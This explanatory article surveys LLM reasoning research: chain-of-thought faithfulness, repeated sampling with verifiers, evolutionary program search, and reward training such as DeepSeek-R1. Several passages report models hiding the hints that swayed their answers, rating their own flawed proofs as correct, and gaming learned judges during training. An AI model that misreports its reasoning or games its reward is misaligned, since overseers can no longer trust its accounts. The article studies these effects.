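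Newer models probably do better. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed Apple's results as "wrong". He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. He has an obvious interest in the matter, and the article gives no new scores on the puzzles. But it also describes an OpenAI reasoning model that solved a well-known open problem in mathematics in May 2026. A long proof contains many steps that depend on each other, so this is strong evidence that long written reasoning doesn't have to fail.

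### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues got a language model to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and changed the rest of the setup. The model was no stronger than the ones Apple had used.

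Their software prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains only the rules, the solution strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt. For every move, the software repeats the prompt until one answer has three more votes than any other. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that a model tends to produce long, unfocused text when its reasoning has gone wrong.

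If a single reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

and the whole task succeeds with that probability raised to the power of the number of moves. Ordinary replies from GPT-4.1-mini were wrong roughly once in a thousand times. The table shows what this implies for 20 disks if errors are independent.

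| Votes ahead required | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | About 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

So almost all of the reliability over a million moves came from the surrounding design. The model's answers were right 99.9% of the time, which is not accurate enough for this task without the votes. More expensive reasoning models were not dramatically better on single moves. The error rate per move stayed about the same with more disks, which fits Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, because no long history builds up when every request starts afresh.

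Voting helps less when errors are correlated, and some of the errors were correlated. One move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. When the software accepted long or badly formatted replies, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those replies removed much of the correlation.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that small errors must ruin long tasks. But Meyerson and colleagues separate insight from execution, and they tested only execution. People supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. The method also works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. That is reasonable to expect when the step is moving a disk, but an idea that appears once in a thousand attempts at an open problem would be outvoted. In early experiments, the researchers had models break up a task themselves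 and vote on how to do it, and got promising results on multiplying long numbers.

### Whether the text is the reasoning

A good deal of evidence suggests that the written steps can mislead readers about how a model reached its answer, although the discussion so far has treated them as the calculation itself. DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers inserted hints pointing to wrong answers into multiple-choice questions. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the models often did not mention them in their written reasoning.

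The written steps can also contradict the answer. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes a Gemini model that was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. The model correctly wrote that 1776 was a leap year because it is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year, but then concluded that 1776 was a normal year. When the journalist tried the question, GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got the leap-year calculation wrong.

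Even meaningless text can sometimes help. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman of New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. But Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which prompting a model to write dots before its answer gave no improvement. Merrill, who also worked on the theorems about written steps, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

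The theory explains how dots could help with some problems and not others. Each extra token gives the network another position, so it can do more calculations at once. If the task is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, different positions can test different combinations. But a dot is the same whatever the network has just calculated, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. For the cup puzzle, the model has to write something that depends on where the cups are.

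What it writes doesn't have to be readable, though. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory is wiped, and in between they can read the board and add one word. They would write down whatever helped them to continue, perhaps in abbreviations or a private code, and much of their thinking would never reach the board. In the same way, the tokens are the only thing that carries information from one pass of a model to the next. (Models do store some internal results to save time, but they could recalculate all of them from the text.)

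Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number can be calculated from all the earlier ones. A program needs the first five numbers to calculate 42, but those numbers don't explain how it does the calculation. A different program could add 10 to each number before storing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would calculate the same sequence, but anyone who assumed the stored numbers were the ones used in the calculation would be wrong about all of them.

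This shows that steps can be useful without being faithful, but it doesn't show how often real models' steps are unfaithful. The researchers Quanta interviewed disagree about how much to conclude from it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that writing out steps improves answers, but says that the text doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it is unnecessary. A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley supports her view. Between 30% and 60% of the steps that open models wrote for mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answers, and removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy.

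Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. He suspects that models perform "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning, and that the written text works like mumbling to jog your memory. Bubeck disagrees and says that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. Outsiders can't easily check this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. The researchers who spoke to Quanta all acknowledged that negative results, especially those from smaller open models, may not apply to the strongest models.

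Kambhampati's results are strong evidence against reading a chain of thought as a record of the model's thinking, but weaker evidence that models don't reason. Claude could work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin without writing anything down, so for problems like that the written steps may be mostly unnecessary. But when a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the model's layers provide, the text has to contain the intermediate results in some form, though not necessarily in plain English. A good test would therefore alter the written steps on problems that the model can't solve without them.

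Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them on questions whose answers are hard to check. This matters less in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it.

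## Making many attempts and choosing among them

If a reader can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, the model doesn't have to find proofs reliably. It can try many times, and somebody can keep an attempt that works. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

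$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 1% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, 9.5% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. A batch of 1,000 contains one success on average, but some batches contain several and others none. Reaching 99% takes about 4,600 attempts. In Cicero's example of letters thrown at random, a single line would have needed about 10⁵³ throws, so a generator with odds of one in 1,000 is already far more likely to succeed than random letters. Repeated attempts can then produce a right answer, if something can recognise it.

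Researchers call the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts *coverage*, or pass@k. To estimate it for one problem, they usually collect a larger number of attempts, N, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

For example, if two of ten attempts are correct, 64 of the 120 possible groups of three contain at least one correct attempt, so pass@3 is 53%.

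### How often an accepted answer is right

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone still has to pick out the correct answer. Suppose the model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and only 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the answers it accepts are right.

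Making more attempts doesn't raise that figure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success when the software submits one of the accepted answers at random. If a is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts it at all, the chance after N attempts is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. The ceiling is a/s, which is 9.1% in this example.

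| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the submitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 9.1% |

The same ceiling is easier to interpret as odds. If the verifier accepts a share τ of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the odds that an accepted answer is right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\tau}{f}$$

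The generator determines the first factor, here 1/999, and the verifier determines the second, here 100. Multiplying them gives odds of about one to ten that an accepted answer is correct. Reliability depends on the verifier as much as on the generator. If the generator were right ten times as often, or the verifier accepted a tenth as many wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise to about 50%.

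### Repeated sampling with real models

The best-known measurements are in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). A DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. The projects' own tests checked the solutions automatically, although about 11% of the issues had tests that gave inconsistent results.

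Brown and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of base models. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, a Pythia model with only 160 million weights produced a correct answer to 0.27% of the problems when given one attempt at each, and to 57% when given 10,000. Text prediction alone could therefore produce many correct answers, though some may have been lucky guesses, because only the final answer counted and many answers are short. A working program is much harder to guess, and on competitive programming problems every Pythia model still scored zero after 10,000 attempts, which left no correct answers for a judge to select. The researchers suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

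The Pythia results also show why success over a whole set of problems grows more slowly than the formula for one problem might suggest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that each mathematics problem followed the formula, with its failure rate falling exponentially. The average over all the problems followed a power law instead, because a few very hard problems remained unsolved long after the others. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts, compared with 0.1% for a single problem with a success rate of one half. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally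 hard. The measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Most of the benefit of extra attempts disappears without an automatic way to check answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the same Llama model's coverage of MATH from 82.9% to 98.44%. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote or with a *reward model*, a network trained to score answers. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting failed here because the right answer was often not the most common one, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi the right move was.

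Even real tests let mistakes through. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. Problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

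Newer work confirms the ceiling, but Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass the standard tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. But it means developers have to measure a verifier's error rate again whenever they change the generator.

Extra computation can also help without a verifier to check the model's answers. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) used self-play to raise a model's average accuracy on difficult programming problems by 35 percentage points. The method failed where the model almost never produced a correct answer to begin with.

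### Three kinds of learned judge

Most problems don't come with tests, so developers often use a language model to judge the answers. An *outcome verifier* scores a complete answer, and a *step-by-step verifier* scores each step of the working. Developers can also ask the model that wrote the answer to judge it.

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. An outcome verifier trained only on final answers may well accept the solution because 1/4 is correct. A step-by-step verifier should reject it because the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. Checking steps can also save effort when one mistake ruins everything after it, but it usually requires more detailed training data or more calls to the verifier.

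Asking several judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's decision with a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The verifier's factor in the odds, which is the ratio of these two rates, therefore fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine votes improved the final success rate by up to 4.8 points.

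### From failed self-correction to self-verification

In 2023, language models were bad at judging their own answers without outside help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then try again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on this kind of help, which is unavailable for a problem nobody has solved.

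The arithmetic is unforgiving for a model that is usually right. If it starts with accuracy p, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)\,r-p\,d$$

If a model that starts at 95.5% repairs half of its mistakes and spoils 5% of its correct answers, it gains 2.3 points and loses 4.8, so its accuracy falls. Debate between copies of a model did not solve the problem either. In the same experiments, three copies of ChatGPT that criticised each other's answers reached 83.0% with nine responses in total, while a vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

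Models could detect some errors, though. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted mistakes in the written working of several open models and found that the models often corrected them as they continued, even without special training for long reasoning. Judging whether a finished proof is sound is harder than correcting a planted mistake, and DeepSeek's researchers found that their model was still poor at it. The model tended to label its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

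Shao, Luo and colleagues dealt with this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) by training the judge first. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the researchers trained a language model, the verifier, to predict the scores and list the errors. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while listing errors that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second judge to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

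They then trained the proof writer to assess its own work, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate assessment. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model rates it perfect, but earns 24% of the maximum reward if the model rates it worthless and correctly explains why. For the hardest problems, the software started with 64 proofs and had the model check each one 64 times. It then kept the best proofs and had the model revise them using some of the criticisms, repeating this until a proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had been completed.

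This system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts graded the final proofs. A single trained network both wrote and checked the proofs, so the system needed no outside checker when it ran. But people had to decide what a good proof is and score the first examples.

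General models can also benefit from checking and refining their proofs, even without specialised training in proof checking. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a procedure that had models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 do this. The procedure solved five of the six Olympiad problems, far more than the same models solved without it.

The results are less consistent outside competition mathematics. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had each of five inexpensive models write three programs per problem for 100 problems. Choosing the program that passed the most of the examples printed with the problem gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, compared with 376 when the model chose. But in 61 of the models' failures, the model's choice was missing or unusable and keeping an available program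 would have worked, so the totals make the models' judgment look worse than it was. On tasks that involved using apps, having DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its own progress every two steps cut its success rate from 49% to 34%.

Open research problems are a harder test. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a system that includes a language-model verifier, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Human experts reached a definite grade on 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, five seemed to be new, and the experts thought none of those five would make a research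 paper by itself. The verifier passed about two flawed answers for every technically correct one, so its approval is useful for deciding which answers to read but isn't enough to establish a discovery.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce this reading. With the figures in the earlier example, an expert would read about 11 accepted answers to find one that is right. In the new method, one process searches a solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another process receives one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious. The researchers expected this to be easier than judging a whole solution. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.68 at separating valid solutions from invalid ones and 0.90 at separating serious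 errors from the other alleged errors.

With both held to the same low limit on rejecting valid solutions, the method left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did, and 57% fewer after further training. It also helped another system settle three conjectures in a branch of the Langlands program, a central area of modern mathematics, and experts confirmed the proofs. So a language-model judge can contribute to research, though it works best when people make the final decision.

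### When a cheap check is enough

Experts have limited time, so it would be best to consult them only when a weak verifier is unsure. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when to do this. They assume that the weak verifier gives each answer a score w between 0 and 1, and that a strong verifier, such as a careful human reader, determines whether the answer is right but uses more resources. They first consider a *calibrated* weak verifier, meaning that its scores match how often the answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

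Let w be the probability that an answer is right. Suppose running a strong check counts as a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer as a loss of 10 and rejecting a right one as a loss of 5. Accepting an answer without the check has an expected loss of 10(1 − w), which is less than 1 if w is above 0.9. Rejecting it without the check has an expected loss of 5w, which is less than 1 if w is below 0.2. The best policy is to accept the answer if w is above 0.9, reject it if w is below 0.2 and run the strong check in between. Different losses move the two thresholds, but the policy keeps this form.

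The weak verifier's scores need to be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1, as well as calibrated. If half of all answers are right, a verifier that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because every case still goes to the strong verifier. Nobody knows in advance how far to trust the scores, so the researchers' software adjusts its thresholds as it runs. It also sends a few of the confident cases, chosen at random, to the strong verifier, because otherwise it couldn't detect the weak verifier's confident mistakes.

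They tested this on small Sudoku puzzles, checking one digit at a time. The model solved 33.6% of the puzzles using only the weak verifier. Strong checks on every step raised this to 44.2%, with 5.32 checks per puzzle, while the selective method reached 43.1% with 2.87. The selective method saved fewer strong checks on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak verifier's scores were less decisive. It solved 60% of those problems with 2 strong checks per problem, while strongly checking every step solved 63.5% with 2.8. Weak verifiers are likely to be least decisive on problems near the limit of what anyone can solve, where experts' time is also scarcest.

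### Loops that build on their successes

Repeated sampling discards every attempt except the one finally chosen. A search can do much better if it keeps partial successes and builds on them. In Cicero's example of letters thrown at random, the text appears far sooner if someone keeps the correct letters in place after each throw.

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in December 2023, works this way. One of its problems was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, so that no three lie on a line. (Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the opposite side.) The researchers wrote a short program that takes the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They left the function that sets the priorities for the language model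 to improve, in a loop with three stages:

1. **Proposal.** The software shows the model earlier versions of the function, ordered by score, and the model writes a new one.
2. **Scoring.** The software runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting set. It discards functions that crash or break the rules.
3. **Selection.** The software stores the working functions in several separate groups and favours high scorers when it builds the next prompt. From time to time it replaces the weakest groups with copies from stronger ones, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

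After about a million proposals, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the largest previously known. The proposals came from Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 fine-tuned on code, which the researchers did not train further on the problem. Most of the proposals were useless, but the result was new and correct. It came as a short program, so mathematicians could read how the construction works.

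AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop with stronger Gemini models and can edit many parts of a long program. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four tables of numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two tables that needs seven instead of eight, and applying it at two levels multiplies four-by-four tables with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve repeatedly improved a program that searches for such methods, and the improved program found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. When the developers stopped feeding successful programs back into the prompts, the results became clearly worse, so the model's ability to write code only partly explains them.

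Both systems use general-purpose language models. People designed the database of programs and the rules for selecting from it, but these work unchanged on many problems. For each problem, people also had to write a starting program and a scoring program, and their choice of score determined what counted as progress. Both systems rely on scores that distinguish slightly better answers from slightly worse ones. For example, a set of 480 points scores higher than a set of 450. Such scores are rarely available for half-finished proofs.

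## Training on correct answers: new reasoning or better selection

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve put successful programs back into the prompt without changing the language model's weights. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also combines repeated attempts with an automatic check, but it changes the weights so that the model is more likely to succeed on its first attempt next time. The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples of good reasoning.

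### From a checked answer to a changed weight

Each round of training covered 32 questions and had four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs tests. The model also earns a reward for putting its working and its answer in the right format.
3. The software works out how much better or worse each answer did than the others in its group.
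4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The third step produces a number called the advantage. If the $G$ answers in a group earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, which gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore gets a bigger push than a routine one. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, nothing stands out from the group and the question has no effect.

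For a right answer, the fourth step is much like a pretraining step on a document containing that answer, scaled by the advantage, and for a wrong answer it goes in the opposite direction. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution also becomes more probable. The method also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

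After 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's written working had grown much longer, though nobody had rewarded length. It had also become hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added fine-tuning on readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

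R1-Zero has the same layers as the base model and still writes one token at a time, with no added reasoning module. People designed the check that scored its answers in training, and they collected the questions and correct answers the check relied on. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge for these tasks because a model in training tends to find answers that score well without being good.

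Comparing answers within groups also seems to limit this training, because rewards can directly strengthen only what the model already does occasionally. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 will contain a right answer only 1.6% of the time, and the other groups provide no signal about correctness.

### What the base model could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reward training had created any new ability. If it had, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve even with many attempts. They compared each trained model's coverage (pass@k) with that of the model it was trained from. For mathematics, the starting models were Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran similar comparisons on programming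 and on mathematics problems with pictures.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models were better. The base models caught up at tens to hundreds of attempts, then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In programming, a trained model solved 20 problems from one part of a benchmark, and the model it was trained from solved 19 of those 20.

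Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training, using 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Rounds of training | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 rounds produced most of the improvement and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 rounds raised single-attempt accuracy by only three points and lowered coverage by more than four points.

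A model can lose coverage even when training works as intended. Suppose that 90 of 100 similar-looking problems can be solved only with algebra and the other ten only with a diagram. A base model that tries algebra nine times in ten and a diagram otherwise solves 82% of them with one attempt and nearly all of them with 50. Algebra earns more rewards, so training pushes the model towards it. Once the model always uses algebra, it solves 90% of the problems whether it gets one attempt or 50.

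Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trace the loss to this kind of choice, which they call a fork in the road. They fine-tuned small models on star-shaped graphs like the ones Bachmann and Nagarajan used. When the examples gave the path from the centre outwards, they didn't explain the first step. Single-attempt accuracy rose steadily, but coverage over many attempts rose and then fell, and the models became very confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong. When the examples gave the path backwards, there was no choice to make and coverage stayed close to perfect. Rewards are not the only cause of the loss, since most of these experiments used fine-tuning, but the same contrast appeared with reward training.

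The arrangement of the examples also matters. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in code. Coverage held up well when every problem came with both kinds of solution, but fell sharply when each came with only one, although the overall mix was the same. Encouraging variety in the first few tokens restored part of the lost coverage, so the training had apparently suppressed the other approaches without erasing them.

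Yue and colleagues found that one training method did raise coverage. A 7-billion-weight model trained on step-by-step working from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. It learned new methods through ordinary next-token prediction, because the text contained them, while rewards mostly changed how often a model used the methods it already had. This counts against the view that reasoning comes from rewards and that prediction only imitates. The result doesn't explain how the first model to use a method acquires it.

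### Guesses, longer training and a few decisive words

Lucky guesses count towards coverage, which is a serious weakness on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right answer within 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore also required correct working, as judged by a language model. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on rewards beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

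They also explain why a check on final answers can improve the working. Let $c$ be the share of attempts with sound working, and suppose that sound working leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound working with probability $\beta$. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for sound working},\qquad \frac{-c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{for unsound working}$$

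where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $c$ is 0.3, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2, these come to about 1.0 and −0.43. So training favours sound working on average, although the check never looks at it. But the result needs $\alpha$ to exceed $\beta$, and it needs some sound working to begin with. It explains how good reasoning becomes more common, but not how a new kind of reasoning would arise.

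Guessing probably accounts for some of the base models' lead, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of six AIME problems whose solutions they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Wen and colleagues cite other researchers who found that a trained model kept its advantage on a newer programming benchmark, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

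Another reply is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues followed their model for 450 rounds, while R1-Zero was trained for 10,400. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a much longer run on a model with 1.5 billion weights. It took about 16,000 hours of processor time and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The developers periodically replaced the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and by 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains were measured with a single attempt, so they don't show whether coverage changed. The model had also learned from R1's working before the run began. According to Wen and colleagues, one group detected new reasoning patterns after reward training but also acknowledged a loss of coverage.

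Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked more directly for the words that make a reward-trained model more accurate than its base model. They ran a base model with 4 billion weights alongside its reward-trained version. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, the software used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems, the base model's accuracy was 10.0%, the trained model's 19.3% and the combination's 18.4%, so the substituted tokens recovered about 90% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

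The combination also kept more variety. With 256 attempts at each problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. The trained model's decisions were therefore more useful than its own coverage suggests.

Part of this dispute is about what "already in the base model" means. Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so a base model could write any proof if it had unlimited attempts. The important difference is how many attempts it needs. If a proof depends on 100 decisions, a model that gets each one right half the time will complete it about once in 10³⁰ attempts, while a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will complete it about once in 170. Better selection at every step can therefore produce a proof that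 nobody would otherwise have seen. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that training had little such effect for the models and benchmarks they examined, but those models had at most 32 billion weights, and much more training could have a different effect.

### Sharpening a base model without training it

If rewards mostly make a model's better answers more frequent, the same might be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by changing how they sampled text from the model. If the model gives a complete answer probability $p$, their method aims to draw it with probability proportional to $p^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ set to 4, which favours answers that were already probable.

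The usual way of sharpening, which developers call lowering the temperature, raises each token's probability to a power separately. The new method does this to the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and the second to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. Lowering the temperature can square the probabilities of the two starts, 0.4 and 0.6, so that the software chooses the second start 69% of the time. If the new method squares the probabilities of the four complete answers, the software chooses the first start 57% of the time. In effect, the new method takes later tokens into account and favors an opening that leads to at least one very probable answer.

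Nobody can list all possible answers, so the software approximates. It writes a stretch of text, picks a random position and rewrites everything after that point. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends mainly on the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions. After ten attempts, it writes the next stretch and repeats the process. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The reward training used only mathematics problems.

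| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Most of the improvement came from low temperature alone, which takes no extra computation. Karan and Du's method came close to reward training and kept the base model's coverage, but it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy from a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

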